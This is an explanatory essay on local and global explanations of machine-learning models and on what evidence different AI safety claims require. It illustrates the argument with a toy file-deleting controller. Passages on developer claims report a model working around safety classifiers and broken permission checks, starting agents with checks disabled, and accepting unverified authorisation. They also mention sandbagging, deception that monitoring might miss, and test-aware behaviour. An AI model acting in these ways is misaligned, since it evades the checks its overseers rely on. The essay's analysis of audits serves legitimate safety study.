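# Local and global explanations of AI models, and which of them safety claims require

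## Explaining one decision and explaining a whole model

A local explanation of a machine-learning model accounts for its output on one particular input, such as a bank's system turning down a particular applicant. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across inputs, such as which facts about applicants sway the bank's system in general. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) was an early paper to make this distinction, and it described different uses for each kind. Someone who needs a justification for a specific decision wants a local explanation, while a scientist looking for patterns or an auditor looking for bias may want a global one. The paper also gave safety as a reason for wanting explanations. Nobody can list every scenario in which a system doing a complex task might fail, so people hope to check the system's reasoning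 instead.

The distinction grew out of dissatisfaction with feature selection, a family of methods that rank input features by their usefulness over a whole training set. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) objected that such a ranking describes the dataset as a whole and can hide what happens at a single point. They proposed "local explanation vectors". For a classifier that outputs a probability, this vector is the gradient of the probability at a given input, and each entry measures how steeply the probability rises or falls as one feature increases. One of their tests used a model that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations. Across all compounds, the presence of an epoxide group tended to push the prediction towards "mutagenic". Among steroids with an epoxide group, almost all the gradients for that feature were slightly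 negative, which agrees with an established finding that steroids are immune to this effect. Baehrens and colleagues traced the idea of explaining individual cases back to expert systems, where Suermondt in 1992 measured how much a conclusion changed when one piece of evidence was removed.

In the steroid case, the local explanation contained information that averaging had removed from the global one. Safety arguments usually require the opposite step, from explanations of particular decisions to a claim about the whole model.

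### A controller with four inputs

Most of this literature treats a model as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, which here are actions. The input domain $\mathbb{F}$ is the set of all inputs that a claim covers. Each input $x$ consists of features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such as an applicant's income or the words of a message.

A hypothetical controller decides what an automated system does with a batch of files. It reads four yes/no inputs: *approved* (a person has approved the operation), *sandbox* (the operation runs in a sealed test environment), *urgent* (the request carries an urgent flag) and *keyword* (the request contains a certain word). It may proceed, ask a person, or delete the files. Its domain has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of inputs. The controller deletes on exactly one of them: approved = no, sandbox = no, urgent = yes, keyword = yes. On the other fifteen it proceeds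 or asks. The difference between those two doesn't matter below, so both count as "not delete".

The controller is useful because anyone can read its rule and compare what an explanation suggests with what is actually true. An auditor of a trained neural network has no such rule to read.

### Explanations of one decision

Attribution scores are the most familiar kind of local explanation. An attribution method takes a model and one input and gives each feature a number, which is meant to be its share of the credit or blame for the output. Many of these methods borrow from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide what they earned together. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained single predictions this way in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications Using Game Theory*, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) developed the approach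 into SHAP, now a standard tool. Both are based on the Shapley value. To calculate it for a feature, one starts from a reference input, switches the features one at a time to their actual values, records how much the output changes when that feature is switched, and averages this change over every possible order.

The controller's one deletion shows how much an explanation depends on the reference input. "Delete" counts as 1 and "not delete" as 0. If the reference differs in all four features (approved = yes, sandbox = yes, urgent = no, keyword = no), the output changes only when the last feature is switched, whichever feature that is. Each feature comes last in a quarter of the orders, so each scores ¼. If the reference differs only in approved = yes, *approved* scores 1 and the others score 0. Both sets of scores are correct for the same decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive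 Feature Attribution*, survey such choices in attribution methods and conclude that no method avoids them. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5.

With images, the scores usually appear as a saliency map, which highlights the areas that led to the classification. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) give the example of a map that might highlight a German Shepherd's large muzzle when a model classifies the animal as a dog. They point out that such a map does not help a person see what would have led to a different outcome.

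Local approximations replace the model, near one input, with a simpler one. The best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* The method makes many variants of the input, for example by dropping words from a text, and runs the model on each. It then weights the results by how close each variant lies to the original and fits a simple model to them, typically a weighted sum of a few features. In symbols, the explanation is

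$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $G$ is the stock of simple models, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the candidate $g$ matches $f$ in that neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. LIME can expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and found it leaning on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either.

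They also stated explicitly that a good match near one input does not imply a good match elsewhere. For example, the controller does not delete when approved = yes, sandbox = yes, urgent = no and keyword = no, or when at most two of those values are changed. A simple model that always outputs "not delete" therefore matches the controller on all eleven inputs in this neighbourhood, but it is wrong about the input with all four values changed, where the controller does delete.

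Sufficient reasons work differently, since they come as conditions instead of scores. A sufficient reason is a set $S$ of features which, held at their present values, fix the output whatever the other features are. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition as

$$\forall z \in \mathbb{F}: \quad f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

Here $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ is the input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $z$. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) lists "PI-explanation" and "abductive explanation" as other names for this kind of explanation. Some writers reserve the term for minimal sets, from which no feature can be removed.

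Suppose the controller receives a request with approved = yes, sandbox = no, urgent = yes and keyword = yes, and does not delete. The single feature *approved* is a sufficient reason for this decision, because the only input that leads to deletion has approved = no. With approved = yes, the controller does not delete under any of the eight combinations of the other three features. So this explanation of one decision holds for eight inputs, half the domain. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, prove more generally that if two inputs share a sufficient reason, the model must make the same decision on both. The set of inputs for which a local explanation is meant to hold is its region. A sufficient reason has an exact region, which here is the eight inputs with approved = yes. The explanation gives no information about the other eight inputs, which include the one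 that leads to deletion.

A contrastive reason is a set of features which can be changed so that the output changes. The formula swaps "for all" for "there exists":

$$\exists z \in \mathbb{F}: \quad f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x)$$

This time the features in $S$ take new values from $z$ and the rest stay as they were. Where a sufficient reason answers "why?", a contrastive reason answers "why not something else?". For the request just described, *approved* is also a contrastive reason, because flipping it to "no" produces the deletion. The minimal reasons of both kinds for three of the controller's inputs look like this:

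| Input (approved, sandbox, urgent, keyword) | Output | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, no, yes, yes | not delete | {approved} | {approved} |
| yes, yes, yes, yes | not delete | {approved}; {sandbox} | {approved, sandbox} |
| no, no, yes, yes | delete | {approved, sandbox, urgent, keyword} | {approved}; {sandbox}; {urgent}; {keyword} |

In the second row, either safeguard alone prevents the deletion, so it happens only if both are removed. In the third row, the deletion needs all four values, so changing any one of them stops it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that this pattern is general. For any one input, the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal contrastive reason, and vice versa. A program can therefore compute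 all the reasons of one kind from a complete list of the other.

Ignatiev and colleagues also distinguish heuristic explanations, which come with no formal guarantee about the model, from rigorous ones, which a program derives from a logical description of the model. LIME's explanations are heuristic, while a sufficient reason that a program has proved is rigorous and holds for every input in its region.

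### Explanations of the whole model

A global explanation does not refer to a particular $x$. For example, "The controller deletes exactly when approved = no, sandbox = no, urgent = yes and keyword = yes" covers all sixteen inputs without error. Many global explanations are looser. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls an explanation global if it is valid on the complete input space, whereas *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) requires only a simple model that approximates the original well on a stated region, such as the inputs on which people intend to use it. The word "global" has other senses too, and any global explanation needs a statement of exactly which inputs it covers and how closely it matches the model on them.

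### How hard the questions are

The controller has four yes/no inputs, so anyone can answer every question about it by listing sixteen cases. Each additional input doubles the list, and at 300 inputs it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than any computer will ever check. Computational complexity theory sorts questions by how fast the work grows as the problem grows. Questions about a larger controller, with $n$ yes/no inputs and inner workings too complicated to read, can illustrate its main classes.

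We can easily check whether the controller deletes on a particular input by running it on that input. Questions like this belong to P, the class of yes/no questions that some method can answer in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

Answering "Is there any input on which the controller deletes?" may take a long search. But if the answer is yes, any such input is a short proof, which anyone can check by running the controller on it once. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly.

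The opposite question is whether the controller never deletes. Here a "no" answer has a short proof, which is a single input that makes the controller delete, called a counterexample. A "yes" answer covers all $2^n$ inputs, and nobody knows a short way to prove it in general. Questions of this kind make up the class coNP. Whether *approved* = yes is a sufficient reason for not deleting is also a coNP question, because it asks whether the controller never deletes on any input where *approved* = yes.

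The class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p") includes questions that involve a further step, such as "For this input, are there two features or fewer whose present values rule out deletion, whatever the others are?" Answering this requires finding a suitable set of features and then confirming that it works in all cases. Even a correct guess is hard to verify, because the verification is itself a coNP question.

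The last class, #P ("sharp-P"), contains counting questions such as "On how many inputs does the controller delete?" The small controller deletes on one in sixteen inputs, or one in eight requests without approval. A count settles the earlier question of whether any deleting input exists, and also measures how common such inputs are.

Every problem in P is also in NP and in coNP, and every problem in either of those is also in Σ₂ᵖ. Most researchers believe that each step up adds harder problems, though nobody has proved it. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, meaning that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

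Until recently, many researchers held a stronger belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three terms each. The hypothesis is false, as Cook explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that solves the problem, and even counts the solutions, in a number of steps that grows more slowly than any exponential $2^{cn}$ with $c > 0$. That is still far more than a fixed power of $n$, and whether P equals NP remains open. Little has changed in practice. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October 2026, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive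 search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, formalized the question of how hard a model is to explain. They imagine an author whose paper a journal's automated system has rejected. The author could ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, for a set of features that guaranteed rejection regardless of content (say, more than ten pages in a font below 11 points), or for the share of papers with certain features that get in. Barceló and colleagues call these contrastive, sufficient-reason and counting questions "explainability queries". They propose that one class of models is more interpretable than another if such queries about it fall into an easier complexity class.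 All their queries were local. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the framework to global queries and found that neither kind is always easier to compute.

Besides the effort of producing explanations, an auditor has to consider how much of a model's behavior they cover. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that several well-chosen predictions, each with its explanation, could give people a global understanding of a model and help them decide whether to trust it. But suppose the four-input controller works for a year in which every request happens to have approval. It deletes nothing, and for each decision the auditor has a rigorous explanation, *approved* = yes, with a proof. These explanations are all true, but they don't establish what the controller would do without approval, so they can't show that it will never delete anything.

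## What different safety claims require as evidence

The auditor's year of explanations could not support the claim "never deletes" because that claim covers every input. Other claims about AI systems concern a single decision or a share of all uses, and need different evidence.

Let $a$ stand for an action, such as deleting files. "The model can do $a$" means that $f(x) = a$ for at least one input $x$. The universal safety claim "the model never does $a$" means that $f(x) \neq a$ for every input in the domain. Language models generate text partly at random, so $x$ has to include the random choices as well as the prompt. Otherwise a prompt could pass a check and still produce the action on a later run.

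The examples in the table below come from four documents. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers explanations of individual decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the company's pre-release tests. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is open to anyone and Mythos has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces the next version. The last example is a college admissions program that Darwiche and Hirth invented.

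| Claim | Example | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this decision was made | Article 86: "the main elements of the decision taken" | If the answer is a sufficient reason, a proof that those features fix the output | An input with the same values for those features and a different output |
| The model can do $a$: $\exists x: f(x) = a$ | Anthropic: "formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours" | One success | A proof that no input produces $a$ |
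| It never does $a$: $\forall x: f(x) \neq a$ | Anthropic: "Claude outputs text only" | A proof that covers every input | One input that produces $a$ |
| It never does $a$ unless $C$ holds: $\forall x: f(x) = a \Rightarrow C(x)$ | Anthropic: "Direct access to Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted individuals and organizations" | A proof that covers every input on which $C$ fails | One case of $a$ without $C$ |
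| It does $a$ less than once in a million uses: $\Pr[f(x) = a] < 10^{-6}$ | Anthropic, with a looser limit: "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" | A large random sample of real uses and a reliable way to detect $a$ | More cases of $a$ than the limit makes plausible |
| It never uses feature $i$ | Darwiche and Hirth: admissions should not depend on an applicant's hometown | A proof that changing $i$ alone never changes the output | Two inputs that differ only in $i$ and get different outputs |

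### Reasons for one decision

Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, for example in recruitment or education. People seriously affected by the decision have the right to ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right does not cover high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure. Its chapter of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. However, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the rules that classify the relevant systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

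BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumers' organisation, argues that explanations of AI decisions must enable people to challenge those decisions effectively. For that purpose, an explanation should be specific enough to be proved wrong. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because of her income and debts. If the bank means that these two facts were sufficient for refusal, she can refute it by finding someone with the same income and debts whom the system accepted. If the bank instead gives her attribution scores, no other applicant's result could refute them, because the scores also depend on the reference input that the bank chose.

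A proved sufficient reason is a universal claim, though a narrow one. For example, if an applicant's income and debts are proved sufficient for a loan refusal, then the model refuses every applicant with the same income and debts, whatever else is true of them.

European courts disagree about whether people should get local reasons. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, in which an Advocate General, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, wanted explanations to include both the overall weights of the factors and the reasons for the particular result. An appeal court in Amsterdam required only the overall weights, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) read the EU's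 data protection law as requiring a general account when an organisation collects someone's data, and probably reasons for the individual result when that person asks. They also read the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 as requiring local reasons, because a lender that turns someone down must state its principal reasons.

Overall weights would be a poor answer to the applicant's question, because a factor can push most cases one way and hers the other, as with the epoxide group in steroids.

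### What developers claim about their models

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, though not how reliably. For example, Anthropic's new model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A failed test is weaker evidence that a model cannot do something, because that claim covers every way of using the model, and it might pass with better instructions or more time.

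Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Testing these claims directly would mean letting a user build a weapon, so evaluators rely on substitute tasks, such as designing RNA sequences. Anthropic says it holds its judgement "with some uncertainty".

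"Claude outputs text only" is the clearest claim in the same document about something the model never does. If every unit of output the model can produce stands for a piece of text, no input will make it produce a picture. An engineer can confirm this without knowing why Claude writes what it does. But this is hardly a safety claim, and Anthropic is more cautious about harmful behaviour. It reports that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. This covers only the outputs that Anthropic monitored and the behaviour that its monitoring can detect, so it would still be true if the model had deceived someone and the monitoring had missed it.

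Anthropic was similarly careful in June 2026, when it wrote that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards appeared to be "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", conceding that a counterexample may exist. However, one heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an unqualified negative claim, "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". This claim concerns what drives the model's actions, so a record of its outputs cannot settle it, and evidence about the network's internal parts becomes relevant.

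Developers also make claims about the overall level of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic used almost the same words in a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed the second report and agreed with its conclusion, but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

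By September, Anthropic rated the risk as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A single incident refutes the claim that a model never misbehaves in a test, but it only shifts an estimate of catastrophic risk. Making such an estimate requires judging how much each piece of evidence should count.

### Conditions and rates

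"Never does $a$ unless $C$ holds" is the same claim as "never does $a$" restricted to inputs where $C$ fails. To test Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5.1, one would therefore check whether anyone who has not been vetted has direct access.

The choice of condition determines which guarantee a proof provides. In the four-input controller, *approved* = yes is a sufficient reason for not deleting, and proving this establishes that the controller never deletes when approval is given. The owner of the files wants a different guarantee, that it never deletes without a person's approval. That guarantee is false, because the controller's one deletion happens without approval.

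A condition about the world can also differ from what the model receives as input. The controller reads a yes or no labelled *approved*, and someone could set it to "yes" without asking anybody. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5, another of its models, to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A proof that a model acts only when its input contains an authorisation would still hold if the authorisation were fake, even though the model would have acted without permission.

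Claims about rates allow some failures. Anthropic's monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting other agents with permission checks turned off. The stated limit of 0.01% is consistent with 99 such cases in a million monitored completions.

A rate also depends on which uses are counted. The four-input controller deletes on one in sixteen inputs, but its deletion rate was zero in the year when every request had approval. For the same reason, a rate in tests may differ from the rate in ordinary use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked its recognition of a test to a choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes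 the model's behaviour.

### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

A claim that a model never uses some feature compares pairs of inputs. In the notation for sufficient reasons, it is

$$\forall x, z \in \mathbb{F}: \quad f(x_{\bar S}; z_S) = f(x), \quad \text{where } S = \{i\}$$

This means that changing only the value of feature $i$ never changes the output. Darwiche and Hirth study such claims for protected features, which a system should not use in its decisions. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier biased if at least one of its decisions is biased.

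Darwiche and Hirth describe an admissions program that accepts applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three conditions: they passed the entrance exam, they are male, or they come from a rich hometown. The protected features are gender and hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown, so the program admits him. The decision has two minimal sufficient reasons, {grades, male} and {grades, hometown}. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when all its minimal sufficient reasons contain a protected feature, as both do here. The program would have rejected Bob if he were a woman from a poorer town.

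Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission has two minimal sufficient reasons, {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}. Because of {grades, exam}, she would get in whatever her gender or hometown, so the decision is not biased. But {grades, hometown} proves that the classifier is biased. For example, Nancy and Heather both have good grades and failed the exam, and they differ only in their hometowns. The program admits Heather, whose hometown is rich, and rejects Nancy.

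A classifier is biased exactly when some decision has a minimal sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. The reason must be minimal because a larger set can include features the decision doesn't need. The set {grades, exam, hometown} guarantees Lisa's admission, but grades and exam are enough, so including hometown doesn't show bias.

One explained decision can therefore refute "never uses hometown", even if that decision is unbiased. An explanation that contains no protected features does not prove the claim. Of the program's sixteen input combinations, four lead to biased decisions. Another four lead to unbiased decisions, like Lisa's, with a protected feature in one of their reasons. In the remaining eight, no minimal sufficient reason contains a protected feature. An auditor who saw only those eight would find no sign of bias, even with every reason for every decision.

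A proof that a classifier never uses a feature does not show that it doesn't use a substitute. For example, a classifier that ignores gender might still treat women differently because it uses another feature that is correlated with gender.

### When one explanation settles "never"

The four-input controller provides a case similar to Lisa's. For one request that did not lead to a deletion, {*approved*} was a contrastive reason, meaning that the controller would have deleted without approval. An explanation of a decision not to delete can therefore refute the claim "never deletes" before the controller has deleted anything. The auditor can confirm this by running the controller on the changed input in a safe setting.

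Establishing a "never" claim from one decision requires a guarantee that covers the whole domain. The sufficient reason {*approved*} covers only half of it. A sufficient reason covers all of it only if it is the empty set, with no features held fixed. Darwiche and Hirth point out that this happens when a classifier always gives the same output.

If a controller never deletes, an explanation of a single decision could prove it by stating that the controller did not delete and that no feature made any difference. But proving that explanation correct requires showing that the controller gives the same output on every input. That already includes a proof that it never deletes, so the explanation doesn't make the universal claim any easier to prove.

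### Whether safety claims need global explanations

Since explanations of single decisions usually leave most inputs open, it is tempting to conclude that safety claims need global explanations. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The most important safety claims say that a model never takes some action on any input in the domain.
2. A local explanation accounts for one decision and leaves other inputs open.
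3. Any explanation that is not local is global.
4. Therefore, only a global explanation can establish the most important safety claims.

Premise 1 is reasonable for actions that would be disastrous even once. Developers mostly make weaker claims, though, and a single case or a good sample can support some of them. Premise 2 is right about attribution scores and saliency maps, but a proved sufficient reason covers a whole region of inputs. The guarantee is what matters there, and Bassan and colleagues accordingly describe explanations with provable guarantees, whether local or global, as crucial in safety-critical systems.

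The larger problem is that the conclusion does not follow, because the premises compare two kinds of explanation without showing that a safety claim needs an explanation at all. Running the four-input controller on all sixteen input combinations shows for certain whether it ever deletes, without explaining any of its decisions.

A correct global explanation may also fail to settle the question. Bassan and colleagues define a global sufficient reason as a set $S$ of features that is a sufficient reason at every input in the domain:

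$$\forall x, z \in \mathbb{F}: \quad f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

If $S$ is the empty set, every feature takes its value from $z$, and the condition becomes $f(z) = f(x)$ for all $x$ and $z$. This holds for a controller that never deletes and for one that always deletes, so the empty set is a correct global sufficient reason for both and doesn't distinguish them. Larger sets have the same problem, because the definition depends only on whether outputs are equal. Swapping "delete" and "not delete" throughout a controller would leave the features in all its sufficient reasons unchanged.

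Such an explanation is much more useful when the outputs are included. If $S$ contains $k$ yes/no features, the model's output depends only on those features, so running it once for each of their $2^k$ combinations gives its output on every input. A controller with an empty global sufficient reason needs one run. A model with 300 yes/no features whose output depended on only ten of them would need 1,024 runs. The four-input controller must still be run on every combination of its features, because each feature affects the output on some input.

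Conversely, an engineer can prove "never deletes" without describing anything else about the model. For example, a controller might have 300 inputs and choose between proceeding and asking a person by a method nobody can understand. If its last step can output only "proceed" or "ask", an engineer can prove that it never deletes by reading that step. The engineer still wouldn't know which requests it sends to a person.

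One could reply that "this controller never deletes" is itself a global explanation, since it isn't tied to any one input. On that reading, the argument's conclusion is true but unhelpful, because it means only that establishing a claim about every input requires establishing a claim about every input. It gives an auditor no reason to look for an account of how the model makes its decisions.

The argument does work for claims about features. A model ignores feature $i$ if and only if the set of all the other features is a global sufficient reason. The claim is only about what the output depends on, so it doesn't matter which output is which. Someone who wants to show that an admissions program ignores hometowns therefore needs to show that the set of all its other features is a global sufficient reason.

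To support the claim "never deletes", a global explanation has to identify the output and be correct on every input. "The controller does not delete" is a simple approximation of the whole four-input controller and is correct on fifteen of its sixteen input combinations (about 94%), but it is wrong about the only combination on which the controller deletes.

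## What "global" can mean, and which meanings cover every input

In much of the literature, an approximation such as "the controller does not delete" would count as a global explanation. The word "global" has at least four uses, which imply different things about rare inputs.

| What makes the explanation "global" | Example for the four-input controller | Can it support "never deletes"? |
|---|---|---|
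| It is true of every input in the domain | "Deletes exactly when approved = no, sandbox = no, urgent = yes and keyword = yes" | Yes, if it identifies the output (this one refutes the claim) |
| It is true on average over a distribution | "Two random inputs get the same output 88% of the time" | No, because a rare exception barely changes an average |
| It is true on a fixed data set | "No request in last year's log led to a deletion" | Only for the requests in the log |
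| It is a simpler model that imitates the original | "Does not delete", which is right on 94% of inputs | Only with a proof that it never misses a deletion |

### Rules without exceptions

An explanation can have no exceptions and still not cover every input. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) points out that logicians use "global" in a conditional and a categorical sense. A conditionally global rule explains the decision on any input that satisfies the rule, while a categorically global explanation covers the whole classifier. "If approved = yes, the controller does not delete" is global only in the conditional sense, because it covers only half the domain.

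Explanations of the whole classifier, however, tend to be large, because a global sufficient reason has to include every feature that makes a difference anywhere in the domain. Bassan and colleagues note that this often means nearly all of the features, so the reader learns little from the explanation. For the four-input controller, the reason includes all four inputs. Researchers have therefore looked for definitions that allow some exceptions.

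### Averages and rare exceptions

The relaxed definition begins with a single input $x$ and a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over the domain. Take a random input $z$ that has the same values as $x$ on the features in $S$. The set $S$ is a local δ-sufficient reason for $f(x)$ if $z$ gets the same output as $x$ with probability at least $\delta$:

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \geq \delta$$

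Bassan and colleagues obtain the global version by averaging this probability over all $x$. A set $S$ is a global δ-sufficient reason if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big)\Big] \geq \delta$$

If $\delta = 1$ and every input has some chance of being drawn, this definition is equivalent to the strict one. Any lower threshold permits exceptions, and the definition does not limit what the model does on those inputs.

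Consider a larger controller with twenty yes/no features, which deletes on exactly one of its $2^{20}$ (about a million) inputs. All inputs are equally likely, so the probability of deletion is $p = 2^{-20}$. If $S$ is the empty set, no features are held fixed, and $x$ and $z$ are simply two independent random inputs. Their outputs agree if neither leads to deletion or both do, so the empty set's score is

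$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 1 - 2p + 2p^2 \approx 0.999998$$

With a threshold of 0.99999, the empty set is therefore a global δ-sufficient reason. The explanation "no feature matters" meets the threshold even though the controller can still delete the files.

The empty set's local score is $p$, about one in a million, at the one input that leads to deletion, because almost every other input gets a different output. Its local score at every other input is $1-p$. The average gives the deleting input a weight of only $p$, so the low score there barely reduces it.

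Larger sets don't reveal the problem either. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers the averaged score, so in this example every set of features passes a threshold of 0.99999. Holding nineteen of the twenty features fixed gives a score of $1 - 2^{-20}$, or about 0.999999. Only a threshold above that would require all twenty, and an auditor would have to know how rare the deletion is to choose it. Averages work better when exceptions are common. In the four-input controller, the empty set scores 0.88 and any three features score 0.94, so a threshold of 0.95 requires all four.

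Allowing exceptions also means that the explanation may not be unique. Under the strict definition, a model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. Bassan and colleagues prove that under the relaxed definition, the number of minimal reasons can grow in proportion to $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ features. Two auditors using the same model and threshold could therefore report different features and both be right.

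An averaged score can support a claim about rates. If an auditor knows that the twenty-feature controller usually doesn't delete, a score of at least 0.999998 for the empty set implies that it deletes on at most about one random input in a million. A service that handled a million such inputs a day could still delete something about once a day on average.

### What a data set leaves out

To calculate these averages, an auditor needs the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which is rarely available. Bassan and colleagues describe the usual alternative of using a fixed data set instead, such as a sample of the training data. This makes global explanations much easier to compute. However, any input missing from the data set has probability zero, so even a score of exactly 1 gives no information about that input.

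*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) treats the two cases as one definition applied to different sets of inputs, since a sufficient reason can hold on a data set or on the whole feature space. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that reasons based on a sample are much easier to find, but that explanations of different decisions may then conflict. For example, suppose a log of the four-input controller contains only two requests. One has "yes" for all four features and did not lead to a deletion, and the other is the request that led to a deletion. On this log, *approved* = yes is a sufficient reason for not deleting, and *sandbox* = no is a sufficient reason for deleting. A new request with approval but no sandbox satisfies both conditions, so the two explanations imply opposite decisions.

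Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured the gap between a data set and a full domain for a real decision tree that recognises handwritten digits. Simas divided each image into sixteen blocks, reduced each block to one of four values, and trained the tree on 1,257 images. The held-out images provided 510 distinct inputs for the audit. The audit measured how many blocks are needed to reproduce the tree's predictions, right or wrong, so it didn't matter that the tree classified only 76.7% of the held-out images correctly. A set of blocks that is enough to reproduce the predictions is a global sufficient reason for whichever inputs the audit covers.

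Eleven blocks are enough to determine every prediction on the 510 held-out inputs. Across all $4^{16}$ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, fifteen are needed, and only block 13 is unnecessary. The eleven-block set that Simas examined also leaves out blocks 1, 4, 5 and 14. For each of these four, Simas gives a conflicting pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in that block and get different predictions. One pair differs only in block 1, at the top left of the image. A rule that ignores block 1 cannot tell these two inputs apart, so it must get at least one of them wrong. The pair is therefore a counterexample to the claim that the eleven blocks determine every prediction. The held-out data contained no counterexample, because any of the 510 inputs that matched in all eleven blocks also got the same prediction.

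Missing combinations can also make features look interchangeable. On the held-out inputs, five different sets of eleven blocks work equally well, whereas the full domain has a single smallest set. Simas explains why with the example of a vehicle controller that reads two hazard sensors. It brakes when both read 0, steers when only the second reads 1, and continues whenever the first reads 1. Both sensors are needed to tell these three actions apart. But if the inputs only include cases where the sensors agree, the controller never steers, and either sensor is enough to tell whether it brakes or continues.

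Simas did not have to run the tree 4.3 billion times, because a program could compare its 121 leaves instead. Each leaf gives one prediction for a simple range of block values. A large neural network has no such short list of cases, which is one reason people try to replace it with something simpler.

### Substitute models

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates a complicated one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls a surrogate faithful if it gives the same output as the original on every input in the domain, and empirical if it only has to agree with the original on a finite set of inputs. Most surrogates are empirical, including LIME's local models.

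Faithful surrogates exist for some kinds of model, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The survey describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a forest into a single "born-again" tree with identical outputs. If no leaf of that tree outputs "delete", the forest never outputs it either. Another method makes a forest smaller by reweighting its trees and dropping some. It then searches for an input on which the old and new forests disagree, corrects the new one, and repeats until no such input remains.

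For a "never" claim, it is enough that the surrogate deletes on every input where the original does, even if the two models aren't identical. The dangerous error is a missed deletion. If the surrogate deletes where the original wouldn't, that is a false alarm, which an auditor can investigate.

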